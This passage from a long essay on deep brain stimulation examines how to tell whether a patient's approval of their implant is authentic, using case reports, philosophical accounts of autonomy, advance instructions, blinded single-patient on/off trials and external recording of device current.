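Doctors can avoid the influence of the current by reducing it or switching it off before asking for the person's opinion. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after his operation, stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement returned, but his movement deteriorated so badly that he was confined to bed, and they could find no setting that avoided both problems.

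The man could live in a nursing home with a clear mind but almost no use of his body, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors judged him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, and in that state he chose stimulation and the ward. They then had him legally committed, as he wished. Leentjens retold the case 13 years later in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017). This account describes the nursing home option as a lower level of stimulation rather than none, so the man may still have been receiving some current when he chose.

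His choice is useful evidence because manic euphoria could not have produced it. He also knew both lives from experience, unlike a patient deciding before surgery. Being bedridden surely influenced him, but it was a fact about one of the lives he was choosing between, not a distortion of his judgement. He accepted mania so that he could move, but he did not say it was good for him. Glannon discusses this kind of trade-off between physical benefit and psychological harm in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*. If his doctors had found a setting that let him walk without making him manic, he would presumably have taken it.

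Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, argue that doctors should deliberately use the reversibility of DBS to find out what patients authentically prefer. They distinguish between stimulation determining whether a patient is capable of making a decision, as it did for Leentjens' patient, and stimulation influencing which option a patient chooses. The second effect is harder to deal with because a patient might pass a competence test with stimulation on and off, but want different things in each state.

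### Approval with the device on and off

Most published opinions come from people whose device is on. *Becoming more oneself?* reports interviews with 18 people who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens for OCD. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed as people, and one felt less herself. The researchers chose people with varied experiences, so these numbers do not show how common each answer is among patients.

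Mr. B., the man who took to Johnny Cash, was one of the 13. He thought he had become the person he would have been without OCD. Nobody could check this against what he was like as an adult before the illness, because it had begun when he was 13. His wife was glad that he suffered less, but said, "This is not the man I married." He talked to strangers in shops and did not notice when he was annoying people. At other stimulation settings, his compulsions came back at once.

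The interviewees used several methods to judge whether a change was their own. Nine compared themselves with how they had been before the OCD, and some asked people who had known them as children. Mr. B. noticed that he now did things his father used to do. One woman went by how pleased she was with her new behaviour, the method that a euphoria-inducing device would corrupt most easily. Another disliked being less interested in other people but believed that this was who she really was. So approving of a change and recognising oneself in it are different judgements. Feeling like oneself can also conflict with being able to govern one's own life. *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013) examines this dilemma in a Dutch patient with DBS.

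Asking for approval in both states gives four possible results. Each is compatible with a good device and with a bad one:

| On | Off or lower | Closest case | How a good device could produce this | How a bad device could produce this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Leentjens' patient; the German who wanted more current | The benefit is clear in both states | The person remembers the pleasure and wants it back |
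| Approves | Disapproves | No clear case | Illness makes the person reject a useful treatment | The current causes the approval |
| Disapproves | Approves | The woman with the thalamic stimulator | The treatment is unpleasant but worthwhile | The person craves current that they do not enjoy |
| Disapproves | Disapproves | The Parkinson's patient who grabbed a waitress | The person overlooks a slow or hidden benefit | The device does harm that the person can recognise |

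The cases fit only roughly. Nobody recorded whether Leentjens' patient still approved once he was manic, and the German man's device was never off. He asked for 4 volts while receiving 3, which was already treating him. He had also approved of 4 volts while receiving it, so he favoured the higher setting in two different states. Synofzik still had reason to doubt that 4 volts would be good for him.

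Approval with the device both on and off is still the most favourable of the four results. If approval with it on has a likelihood ratio of 1, only what the person says with it off is informative. Suppose that 80% of people with a good device would still want it when it was off, compared with 40% of those with a euphoria-inducing one. The ratio is then 2, which raises the probability that the device is good from 50% to 67%. The 40% figure could be much higher if people had learned to want the device through stimulation, because learned preferences can outlast it.

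The strongest reason for suspicion is that a person approves of the stimulation only while it is on, as we would expect if the stimulation were producing the approval. *Becoming more oneself?* raises the possibility that patients might later reject a manic state as unrealistically good, but leaves open whether they do. Approval could also appear only during stimulation if the person became hopeless whenever it stopped, so we cannot tell from the two opinions alone which state to trust.

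The reverse pattern resembles the case of the woman who compulsively used her pain stimulator. By itself, her wish for the current would have been a poor guide to whether it was doing her good. But many good treatments are unpleasant while they last, and people sensibly choose them in advance. To tell such a treatment from a compulsion, one would have to look for a benefit that lasts after the unpleasantness ends.

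Disapproval is easiest to act on when a person holds it both during an effect of stimulation and after it ends. One woman with OCD found that stimulation increased her sex drive so much that the desire seemed to belong to someone standing next to her. Her therapist changed the settings, and she said, "now it's me again." She rejected this effect both during and after it, but she did not want to end the treatment, and the therapist could remove the effect while keeping the rest.

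### When the unstimulated state is the distorted one

A person's judgement may also be unreliable without stimulation. Surgeons implant these devices because something is wrong with the brain, and in psychiatry the illness may affect the judgement used to assess the device. Someone with severe depression might say that nothing helps, whether their device was excellent or useless, so their disapproval would also have a likelihood ratio near 1. The opinion they give under stimulation could be their first sound one in years.

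Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, cite the extreme case of a 49-year-old woman whose doctors told her that electroconvulsive therapy carried a 1 in 3,000 risk of death. She agreed to have it and said she hoped to be the one. She understood the risk, but she wanted the treatment because it might kill her.

She was not typical. Beeker and colleagues review research in which only 5.4% of depressed hospital patients had impaired understanding when consenting to treatment, and 7.6% had impaired reasoning. Depressed people considering DBS tended to expect too much benefit and too little risk. Beeker and colleagues conclude that most can make their own decisions but often cannot carry them out. A man may sincerely want to get up, go to work and see his friends, but still stay in bed. Two of the three authors have received funding,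 fees or travel support from manufacturers of DBS devices, but the studies of consent do not depend on their opinion of the treatment.

These figures give some reason to listen to the unstimulated patient, though they measure understanding and reasoning more than hope. Someone can describe a treatment's risks correctly and still be unable to imagine enjoying anything again. So it would be a mistake to decide in advance that one state is the real person.

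It would be better to test both states on questions with checkable answers. Beeker and colleagues mention a 72-year-old with Parkinson's who became hypomanic, a milder form of mania, under stimulation. He bought a new car although he had been too disabled to drive for years. He was wrong about a plain fact of his own life, which is a reason to distrust his other opinions in that state. A depressed person could predict how a visit from a friend will go and then record how it went. If they repeatedly predict misery and then report a pleasant afternoon, their belief that treatment is pointless deserves less weight. Such tests would reveal only errors about facts. A person could pass them in both states and still value calm more in one and excitement more in the other.

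### Evidence about one's own reliability

In philosophy, higher-order evidence is evidence about whether one is reasoning well. In his 2010 paper "Higher-Order Evidence", David Christensen imagines someone who solves a logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug. The drug ruins most people's performance on such puzzles but leaves them feeling lucid. Christensen argues that the solver should become much less confident, even though a few people are immune and the solver may be one of them. Learning about the drug gives the solver no new information about the puzzle itself, and checking the answer again would not help much, because the drug would affect the check too.

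If a person with an implant learns that the current can raise their opinion of the treatment, they have a reason to give less weight to their feeling that it is good, though not evidence that it is bad. They should then ask what they would believe from other evidence alone, such as results in similar patients, their bank balance, or the hours they spend on compulsions. They still have to read a bank statement with the same brain, but a device that makes someone feel wonderful is much less likely to make them misread a number than to raise their opinion of the treatment.

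How much a person should doubt their own judgement depends on how likely it is that stimulation has distorted it. A Parkinson's patient who learns that up to 15% of people like them develop an elevated mood has reason to re-examine their good moods, but not to distrust every pleasant day. Someone who learned that a controller had spent a year trying to raise their ratings would have reason to disregard those ratings almost completely.

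One difficulty with this advice is that depression is also a reason to doubt one's own judgement, so an ill person may have to discount their opinion in both states and have very little judgement left to rely on. Another is that a manic person may be unable to respond sensibly to the warning, as Christensen's solver still can. They might hear that the implant makes people overconfident and feel certain that they are an exception. *Becoming more oneself?* compares them to drunk people, who rarely see their state as a problem while it lasts. The advice is most useful to someone who accepts it before the stimulation current changes, or who has asked another person to act on it.

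### Accounts of what makes a desire one's own

Even if the person's judgement is accurate, the wishes behind it may not be their own. Philosophers disagree about whether this depends on what the person now thinks of those wishes or on how the wishes arose.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of free action based on what a person endorses at the time. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as gamble. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wishing not to want to gamble. In his view, people act freely when they act on desires they want to have. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes not to want it, and so does not act freely in this sense.

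On Frankfurt's account, an implanted person should ask, "Do I want to be someone who wants this?" The question works well for the Parkinson's patient who both did and did not want to do what he was doing. The account also supports treating the depressed man who wants to get up but can't, since stimulation could help him act on the desires he endorses. But the question fails if the device changes both a desire and the person's attitude to it. If a controller made someone want to shop and also made them glad to be a keen shopper, they would have no conflict to notice.

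*Becoming more oneself?* repeats another objection. If endorsing a desire makes it one's own, something must make the endorsement one's own too. If that is a third-order desire, it would need a fourth-order desire to support it, and so on without end.

In Alfred Mele's account, autonomy depends partly on how a person acquired their values. In an example from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, a philosopher called Ann has chosen over many years to devote herself to her work. Her colleague Beth has other interests until their dean has her brainwashed overnight into having Ann's values. When Beth wakes up, she examines her new values and endorses them wholeheartedly. Mele argues that she is still not autonomous in the way Ann is, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to control her own mental life. Frankfurt disagreed, holding that how people came to have their desires does not matter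 if they fully identify with them.

John Christman's test is, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if they would not resist the way it developed once they considered it, provided nothing was impairing their reflection. Mr. B. seems to pass the first part. He knew that his liking for Johnny Cash had begun with the stimulator, and he was happy to keep both. The user of a secretly manipulative controller could not apply the test, because they would have a false idea of how their desire arose.

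Mele and Christman would therefore tell an implanted person to find out where a new desire came from before trusting it. This is good advice, but a strict demand to keep one's old values would rule out some successful treatments. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* points out that psychiatric DBS may aim to change values or feelings that belong to the illness. Patients disagree about whether those parts of themselves are authentic. If someone with anorexia stops valuing extreme thinness, the treatment has done what it was meant to do. The historical accounts can allow for this change if the person understood and accepted the aim beforehand. Their implications for changes that nobody foresaw are less clear.

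Christman's condition that nothing impair the person's reflection also brings back the original problem, since the stimulation may be impairing it. The historical accounts still have a practical advantage for detection, because other people can investigate how a desire arose. Only the person can say whether they endorse the desire, and a device that can change desires may be able to change that answer too.

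### Instructions to a later self

A person who expects their judgement to change can leave instructions while they still trust it. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Leentjens' patient did something similar. While competent, he chose stimulation and accepted that he would then have to live on a psychiatric ward. Once he was manic again, his earlier decision took precedence over anything he might say.

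Such instructions are especially useful with an implant because, as Leentjens and colleagues note, a person can decide to stop taking tablets, but most people with DBS depend on a doctor to change the settings. The doctor needs to know which of the patient's requests to follow. Before surgery, a patient could write down what the treatment is for, which changes would worry them, and who may ask for a lower setting if those changes appear. "If I borrow money to start a business, call my sister" is more useful than "make sure I am still myself", because people can act on it without first deciding whether the patient is still the same person.

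A person's judgement before stimulation can be wrong too. A depressed person may write instructions out of despair, or expect too much from the device, and no one can foresee everything that recovery will bring. One man in the OCD interviews had been interested in almost nothing before his operation. Afterwards he began to follow the news, go to museums and work out which films he liked. If he had instructed his doctors to reverse any marked change in his interests, they would have had to take these new interests away from him.

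This suggests that the instructions should require a review rather than a particular outcome. They could require the doctor to lower the current, wait until its effects have worn off, and ask the person again while they both consult the earlier notes. Even this review would need medical care. Beydler and colleagues' patient became depressed and compulsive again after another clinic changed her settings, and within months she was having thoughts of suicide. Leentjens' patient could not get out of bed with less current. The instructions would have to specify how far to lower the current, how long to wait and when to stop.

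The instructions would also have to specify who can cancel them. If the patient can cancel at any time while the device is on, the instructions give no protection against a controller that makes the patient want to cancel. If the patient can never cancel, someone who has recovered may be bound by instructions they no longer agree with. A compromise would be to let the patient cancel only after confirming the decision at a reduced setting, provided that someone other than the controller's operator lowers the setting and checks that it has changed.

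## Tests that compare a person with the device on and off

Lowering the current once and asking the person again gives only one comparison. Moods, symptoms and spending vary from week to week, so a difference between one week with stimulation and one without could easily be chance. If the person knows which week is which, their expectations could also explain the difference. Doctors often make informal comparisons like this, and *An Argument in Favor of Deep Brain Stimulation for Uncommon Movement Disorders* warns that they are prone to bias because nobody is blinded and there is no control condition.

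A better method is to repeat the comparison many times in the same person, in random order, without telling them whether the device is on. Researchers call this an N-of-1 trial, because the number of participants is one. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hogben and Sim presented the idea to doctors in 1953, but it spread only after Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University took it up about thirty years later. More than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published trials. The method works best when symptoms are stable and the treatment takes effect and wears off quickly.

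### How a single-person trial works

San Luciano, Oehrn and colleagues (2024), in *Protocol for combined N-of-1 trials to assess cerebellar neurostimulation for movement disorders*, plan such trials for ten children and young adults with cerebral palsy, who will receive electrodes in the cerebellum to reduce involuntary movements. Doctors first spend several months finding the best settings. Each participant then goes through three two-month blocks, each with one month of effective stimulation and one month of sham. A person who suspected that an implant was making them spend too much money could, with their doctor, follow much the same steps:

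1. Choose the outcomes, and the rule for judging them, before the trial starts. San Luciano and colleagues chose one scale for quality of life and one for movement, and decided that 10 points out of 100 on the first would be a difference that mattered. The worried spender could choose the weekly total of non-essential purchases. Searching through twenty unrelated measures afterwards would give a 64% chance of at least one false positive.
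2. Toss a coin to decide whether on or off comes first in each pair of periods. If on always came first, a slow recovery or the approach of Christmas could look like an effect of the device. Three pairs allow eight possible orders. In the cerebral palsy trial, two participants who take part at the same time never get the same order, which makes it harder for them to work out their settings by comparing notes.
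3. Hide the order from the person and from whoever assesses them. One clinician programs the device and another does the ratings. The sham is a current too weak to have an effect. In a trial for chronic pain, *Deep brain stimulation of the ventral striatum/anterior limb of the internal capsule*, doctors turn the device down to zero volts between the tuning phase and the blinded phase, so that patients have a less vivid memory of stimulation to compare with.
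4. Leave time for each setting to wear off, which researchers call a washout. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* recommends a long enough washout over any attempt to correct for leftover effects in the analysis. De Carvalho and colleagues mention the option of discarding the first measurements in each period or giving them less weight.
5. After each period, have the person and the assessor separately write down whether they think the stimulation was on, how sure they are, and why. The questionnaire in *Behaviourally driven closed-loop beta-tACS enhances beta activity and motor behaviour* offers four answers from "strongly active" to "strongly sham", and a fifth for people who don't know.
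6. Give the data to an independent analyst, who sees the periods labelled only A and B and applies the rule from the first step.

Someone also has to confirm, without relying on the controller, that "off" was truly off.

A device that the person cannot feel is harder for them to detect but easier for others to test fairly, because blinding is easier. Sarah, for example, could not have told a real burst from a sham by sensation alone.

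### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the spender completes ten pairs of periods and spends more with stimulation on in nine of them. If the device had no effect, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the ten pairs could turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. In ten of these, exactly nine pairs show more spending with stimulation on, and in one, all ten do. Nine or more would therefore happen by chance 11 times in 1,024, or about 1% of the time.

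Three pairs of on and off periods are too few to test the effect in one person, because all three would go in the predicted direction by chance one time in eight. With five pairs, that would happen one time in 32. San Luciano and colleagues will combine their ten participants, which gives the group result much more power. They will also collect scores every week, but the four scores from one month can all be high because that month was a good one, so extra scores can't replace extra pairs.

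Even a trial with ten pairs can miss a real effect. If the device raised spending in 80% of pairs, spending would be higher in at least nine of the ten only 38% of the time. Someone who gave such an effect a 50% probability before the trial should still give it about 39% after a result below nine. With one-week periods and no washout, ten pairs take twenty weeks, and the person goes without treatment for half of that time.

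Measuring more often adds less information than the number of measurements suggests, because successive measurements resemble each other. A person in a good mood on Tuesday is more likely than usual to be in a good mood on Wednesday. If the correlation from one day to the next is 0.5 and halves with each further day, 90 daily ratings estimate the average about as precisely as 30 independent ones. An ordinary t-test treats all 90 as independent, so it can give a false positive. De Carvalho and colleagues cite a review in which about 84% of medical N-of-1 studies did not account for this correlation.

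The same reasoning applies to choices. In the earlier example, a device that made café A slightly more rewarding eventually raised the chance of choosing it from 50% to 73%. A test that looks only for an increase, at the usual 5% significance level, needs 28 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting this change. The result is significant if at least 19 of those choices are for A.

This number is optimistic because it applies only if the investigator knows beforehand that café A is the option to watch and that the person would choose it half the time without the device. If the investigator has to measure that baseline rate too, the test needs about 55 choices with stimulation on and another 55 with it off. An investigator who watches twenty habits without knowing which the device affects, or in which direction, needs a stricter threshold for each, which raises the original 27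 choices to about 67. The size of the effect matters most. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% would take more than 600 choices, or almost two years of daily coffee.

### How much a positive test proves

Covert steering is presumably rare, so even if a test were good, most of its positive results would be false alarms. For example, if one in 1,000 devices secretly steered its user's choices, there would be 100 such devices among 100,000. A test that detected 90% of these, but also gave a positive result for 5% of the other 99,900, would produce 90 true positives and 4,995 false ones. A device that tested positive would have less than a 2% chance of steering its user.

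Repeating the test helps enormously if the errors are independent, because each positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18:

| Independent positive results | Probability that the device is steering its user |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1% |
| one | about 2% |
| two | about 25% |
| three | about 85% |

But the errors may well have a common cause. For example, the person might feel a faint tingling when the device is on, have read that implants cause overspending, and relax their budget whenever they notice the tingling. This would produce a false alarm in all three tests. If half of all false alarms had such a lasting cause, 2.5% of devices that do no steering would test positive every time. The ratio for three positives would then be only about 0.73/0.025, or 29, and the probability of steering would be about 3% instead of 85%.

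Someone who gets a positive result should therefore change the method before testing again. A second trial with a weaker current that causes no tingling, or with a different measure and assessor, is far more informative than a repeat of the first.

### Measures besides mood ratings

Mood ratings can miss a change in wanting, which effort measures more directly. A tester can offer small payments for squeezing a handle or pressing a key many times, and record how much work the person will do for each amount. Olds's rats faced a harsher test of the same kind when they crossed an electrified grid to reach their pedal. If the person works harder with stimulation on but doesn't enjoy the reward more, the device may be increasing wanting without liking. In someone with depression, working harder could also be a sign of recovery.

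Another method is to present the same choices in every period, such as sixty pairs of films, or a smaller payment today against a larger one next month. People's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the tester first counts how many differ between two off periods. If six of the sixty film choices differ there and eighteen differ between an on period and an off period, the device is probably affecting the choices. The tester doesn't have to guess beforehand which options the device makes a person more likely to choose.

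Bank statements and phone records show how a person spends money and whom they contact. They often go back to before the operation, and they don't depend on memory. They also reveal a lot about the person's private life, so the person may prefer to give the analyst only weekly totals. Relatives can also report what they observe. In most of the family studies, everyone knew that the patient was receiving stimulation, a weakness that a blinded trial would avoid.

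How a person interprets emotional material may be another useful measure. *Affective bias predicts changes in depression during deep brain stimulation therapy* (Cui, Mocchi and colleagues, 2025) links changes in depression to affective bias, a tendency to see things as more negative or more positive than they are.

### Brain signals that follow recovery

Some implants can record brain activity as well as stimulate it. *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes ten people with severe depression who were treated by stimulating the subcallosal cingulate, a region low in the front of the brain. After 24 weeks, nine had responded and seven were in remission. The team had usable recordings from six of the ten, made with the stimulation briefly off because the current interferes with recording.

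Five of the six had recovered in the typical way. The team trained software to distinguish these patients' first four weeks of treatment, when they were still ill, from their last four, when they were well. The team derived a single signal from this and calculated it for the weeks in between. Classifying patients as ill or well by this signal gave the same result as a standard depression scale in more than 90% of weeks.

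The sixth patient provided a better test because the team had not used that patient's recordings in training. This patient relapsed after four months in remission, and the signal indicated the relapse about five weeks before the depression scale did. In another patient, the signal indicated recovery while the depression score was still high. The psychiatrist's notes showed that this patient had become more anxious, but the core symptoms of depression had not worsened.

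In the week after doctors raised the voltage, the signal moved towards "well", although depression scores did not change consistently. The signal may have reflected an improvement too early or too small for the scale to measure, or it may have responded to the current itself, whether or not the patient was better. There was no sham phase to distinguish these explanations. The training also compared early weeks with late ones, so anything that changes gradually under stimulation could have been mistaken for recovery. The relapse is evidence against that explanation, but it happened in only one patient, and the team analysed it afterwards.

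Alagapan and colleagues also trained software on videos of the patients' weekly interviews. The software distinguished ill weeks from well weeks by movements of the face, eyes and head, and it placed each patient's recovery at roughly the same time as the brain signal did. The two measures may share a source of error, which would make their agreement less convincing than it would normally be. Some of the stimulated fibres influence the muscles around the eyes and in the upper face, so the current might make a patient look better without making them feel better.

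Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, compared a brain signal under real and sham stimulation. They recorded from a small structure near the nucleus accumbens that is involved in fear and anxiety. Patients received two weeks of active stimulation and two weeks of sham in random order, and neither they nor their assessors knew which was which. Slow activity in this structure was lower after the active weeks. It also tended to be lower when depression scores were lower, with a correlation of 0.42. The trial is good evidence that the current changes the signal, but the correlation is too weak for the signal to replace an assessment of the patient.

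Brain data can be analysed in many ways, so it is especially important to choose the method in advance. In *Deep brain stimulation modulates directional limbic connectivity in major depressive disorder*, nine patients had brain scans during active and sham stimulation. One standard analysis of the connections between brain regions found no change, and another found several changes. A researcher who chose the analysis after seeing the results could have reported either one.

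### Blinded trials in depression

Doctors have already run blinded comparisons of psychiatric patients with stimulation on and off, though mainly to learn about groups rather than individuals. Testing soon after surgery has the advantage that patients have not yet learned what stimulation feels like, but doctors don't yet know the best settings. A year later the settings are better, but patients can more easily tell whether the device is on.

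In *Superolateral medial forebrain bundle deep brain stimulation in major depression*, Coenen, Bewernick and colleagues (2019) placed electrodes in a bundle of fibres central to the reward system and gave 16 patients either real or sham stimulation for the first eight weeks. They checked the device at every visit and spent the same time on it in both groups. Patients guessed their group no better than chance. One patient on sham stimulation improved so much that they were convinced the device was on, and one on real stimulation who had not improved was equally convinced it was off. Both groups improved, and the trial did not detect a difference between them. Over the following months, when all the patients knew they were receiving stimulation, all 16 responded at some point.

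*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Ventral Anterior Limb of the Internal Capsule* (Bergfeld, Mantione and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in which researchers first spent about a year adjusting the stimulation settings for 25 patients. Sixteen of them then had a period of active stimulation and a period of sham stimulation, in random order. Their average score on the Hamilton depression scale was 13.6 with active stimulation and 23.1 with sham (p < 0.001), a very large difference.

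Youngerman and Sheth (2017), in *Deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, argue that the long preparation may have exaggerated the difference between active and sham stimulation. Of the nine patients who left before the comparison, eight had not responded to the treatment, so those who remained were more likely to benefit. After a year of programming sessions, patients may also have noticed when the current stopped. Ten had a sudden increase in symptoms during the sham phase. Youngerman and Sheth suspect a nocebo effect, in which people get worse because they expect to. Losing an effective treatment would also cause sudden worsening, and the trial can't distinguish between the two explanations.

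In *Deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder*, Raymaekers, Luyten and colleagues (2017) recorded how well patients guessed whether they were receiving stimulation after a similar period of adjustment. Five of six guessed correctly when the comparison used one week on and one week off, and four of five did when it used two-month periods. They recognised either the relief or mild side effects they had already experienced. One patient who guessed correctly had become worse with stimulation, so the clue was not always relief. The samples were so small that if all six patients in the first comparison had guessed at random, there would still have been an 11% chance of at least five being right.

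Average depression scores in the first comparison were 21.5 without stimulation and 11.5 with it (p = 0.06). But scores had fallen from 24.9 to 14.4 immediately after the operation, before anyone switched the device on, and then returned to 22.3 within two to four weeks. Hope, attention from the team or the small injury from inserting the electrodes briefly produced about as much relief as stimulation later did.

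Patients can guess correctly because a treatment works, even when the trial is well blinded. San Luciano and colleagues plan to count correct guesses as a secondary sign that their stimulation has an effect. The timing of a guess and the reasons for it help to show what gave the treatment away. Bengtsson, Frick and Gingnell (2023), in *Blinding integrity of dorsomedial prefrontal intermittent theta burst stimulation in depression*, asked 49 patients whether they were receiving real or sham magnetic stimulation. After one session, when it was probably too soon for relief from depression to be the clue, 74% were right. This fell to 64% after the fifth session and 56% after the last. A team that asked only at the end would have concluded that the blinding had worked throughout.

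### What expectation does to the results

The best estimate of how much people improve without current comes from OCD. Schruers, Baldi and colleagues (2019) combined the individual results of four blinded trials in *The effects of deep-brain non-stimulation in severe obsessive-compulsive disorder*. Among 24 patients who had the sham period first, the average score on a 40-point scale of OCD symptoms fell from 33 before surgery to 28 after sham, a drop of 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 8.0). Patients who had real stimulation first were only 1.8 points better after sham than before surgery. Schruers and colleagues think these patients may have noticed the loss of the current. None of the trials formally tested whether the blinding worked.

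Expectation may not account for all of the 4.9 points. The operation itself may have had an effect, and people tend to enter trials when their symptoms are worst and then improve somewhat with or without treatment.

In *Effectiveness of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant OCD*, Dufault, Potvin and Patry (2026) found that stimulation lowered scores by 6.9 points more than sham in eight blinded, randomised trials with 83 patients. In 32 unblinded studies without randomisation, scores fell from their starting level by about 14 points within a year and about 17 at later follow-ups. Adding the 4.9-point fall under sham to the 6.9 points from the current gives nearly 12, close to the 14 seen within a year. This is a rough sum, because the studies differed in length and the benefit seems to grow with time. But it suggests that people who compare themselves with how they were before surgery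 could easily credit the current with twice the benefit it provides.

Expectation can affect how people perform as well as what they say. Schruers and colleagues describe an experiment in which Parkinson's patients with stimulators moved their hands faster when they expected to perform well. In another study, Parkinson's patients responded to a placebo when researchers told them they had a 75% chance of receiving the real drug, but not when the stated chance was lower. Tests of effort or speed therefore need blinding as much as mood questionnaires do.

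### When the comparison misleads

An effect that outlasts the current, such as the learned preference for café A, can make a person's choices look the same with the device on and off. It takes about 22 visits to the café without stimulation to remove nine tenths of the device's influence on how the person values the café. For learned preferences, the tester should therefore measure the washout period in experiences rather than days, because a month without stimulation would not reduce that influence if the person never visited the café.

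Benefits can also be slow to arrive. *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a rapid lift in mood in response to cingulate stimulation, followed by gradual improvement over weeks or months. Crowell, Garlow and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing the therapeutic response to deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, report that patients' self-ratings predictably get worse for a while before the improvement becomes stable. Tests with short on and off periods could therefore measure the early lift and miss the lasting benefit, or measure the temporary dip and make a good treatment look harmful.

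Withdrawal is harder to deal with because it looks like proof of benefit. A device might do nothing for a person's depression, but their brain could still have adapted to it. Suppose they score 20 with the device on and would eventually score 20 with it off, but score 28 for the first two weeks after it stops. A trial with two-week periods would find an eight-point "benefit" each time it compared on with off. Randomisation and blinding would not expose the mistake, since the difference is real. A longer off period would, because withdrawal fades and an untreated illness usually doesn't. In the trial by Bergfeld and colleagues, the average score during sham was 23.1, close to the 22.2 before surgery, so the patients as a group had mostly returned to where they started, with little sign of an extra rebound.

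But a long off period can be dangerous, so this kind of test is not safe to try alone at home. Raymaekers and colleagues had to cut the two-month off phase to four weeks for two of their five patients because those patients became so severely depressed. Under a procedure planned in advance, if a patient deteriorated too far, the neurosurgeon started the next condition without telling the patient or the assessors what either condition was. One of the OCD trials had a similar rule, and its off periods lasted a median of 44 days, against 89 for the on periods. Such rules are essential, but they can reveal which condition a patient was in, since a patient whose period ends early can guess why.

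Comparing the controller with a fixed setting chosen by a doctor is sometimes safer and more informative than switching the device off. The person continues to receive treatment, and any difference would come from the controller's decisions rather than from stimulation in general. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, eight patients spent two weeks with constant stimulation and two weeks with adaptive stimulation, which adjusted itself, and rated their symptoms at home. Three patients' individual ratings showed a significant improvement in well-being and movement with adaptive stimulation, but six patients chose to keep it. At least three therefore preferred it without clear evidence in their own ratings that it was better for them. The patients knew which version they had, so even the three clear results could partly reflect expectation.

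If the controller learns, the tester should also stop it from learning during the trial. Otherwise the device may behave differently in the tenth pair than in the first, and the average will not describe its behaviour in either. With learning stopped, the result applies only to the version tested. A controller that can recognise a test might also behave differently during it.

Finally, a trial can detect effects only on what it measures. Ociepka, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation*, gave 62 healthy people weak rhythmic current through the scalp in two sessions and sham stimulation in a third. They found no improvement in tests of memory, attention control or the ability to combine relations. Some earlier experiments with other memory tasks had found improvements. Those results may have been wrong, or the current may affect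 only certain tasks. Similarly, no doctor planning a trial for Mr. B. would have thought to measure how long he listened to Johnny Cash.

### What a positive result means

Suppose the spender buys more with stimulation on in all ten pairs of her trial, neither she nor her assessor can guess the setting, and an outside record confirms that the device was off when it should have been. She then has strong evidence that the device increases her spending.

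She still has to find out whether that is bad. Perhaps she was less depressed in those weeks, had started to leave the house, and was buying clothes for a new job. Or she may have spent the same amount each week on things she didn't want and couldn't afford. She would have to check what she bought, whether she used and enjoyed it, and whether she was getting into debt, and compare this with what she had wanted from the treatment before it began.

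Any psychiatric implant that works should make a difference to something, since patients have it put in to change how they feel and live.

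## Inspecting the device: records, outside monitors and legal duties

The spender's trial depends on an outside record showing that the device was off when it should have been. She can't rely on a message from the controller, because the controller is what she wants to test.

An inspector might want to know what current the device delivered, what the current did to the brain, or why the controller chose to deliver it. An invented log shows how far apart these questions are. The patient's device fires when a signal from her amygdala rises above 50:

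| Time | Amygdala signal | Current | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:58:11 | 43 | none | |
| 21:10:04 | 62 | 1 milliampere | 6 seconds |
| 21:10:31 | 58 | 1 milliampere | 6 seconds |

If this log is complete and accurate, it shows what current the device delivered, but not whether the two bursts relieved distress, made the website on her screen more attractive, or did nothing. Two very different controllers could have produced the same log. One uses a threshold of 50 because that level is associated with distress, which she often feels when she reads the evening news. The other has learned to use 50 because the device then fires while she is on a particular website, and she gives higher ratings after those evenings.

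### Recording the current from outside

Current from a brain implant spreads through the whole head, so electrodes on the scalp can pick it up. Researchers who record brain activity this way in people with stimulators have to work to remove the stimulation pulses from their data. In many DBS systems the current returns to a generator in the chest, so the pulses can also appear on an ordinary ECG.

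A rough calculation shows how strong the trace might be. In a large, uniform conductor, a current I from a small contact produces this voltage at a distance r:

V = I / (4πσr)

Here σ is the conductivity of the tissue, about 0.3 siemens per metre for brain. One milliampere at a depth of six centimetres gives about 4.4 millivolts, while the brain's own activity usually measures less than 0.1 millivolts at the scalp. If the current returns through a second contact three millimetres from the first, the two fields nearly cancel and at most about 0.2 millivolts remain. The skull weakens the signal further in both cases. But a six-second burst at 100 pulses a second contains 600 pulses, and averaging them reduces random noise by a factor of √600, or about 24. A technician who knows the pulse rate could therefore detect a faint signal. The recorder must be fast, because a pulse often lasts about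 a tenth of a millisecond.

Such a recording would show when the device fired, at what rate, and whether the strength had changed. It would not reliably show which contacts were active, and it would miss focused ultrasound, which sends sound instead of current into the brain. The person has to trust whoever supplies the recorder and reads the result, but not the implant's manufacturer.

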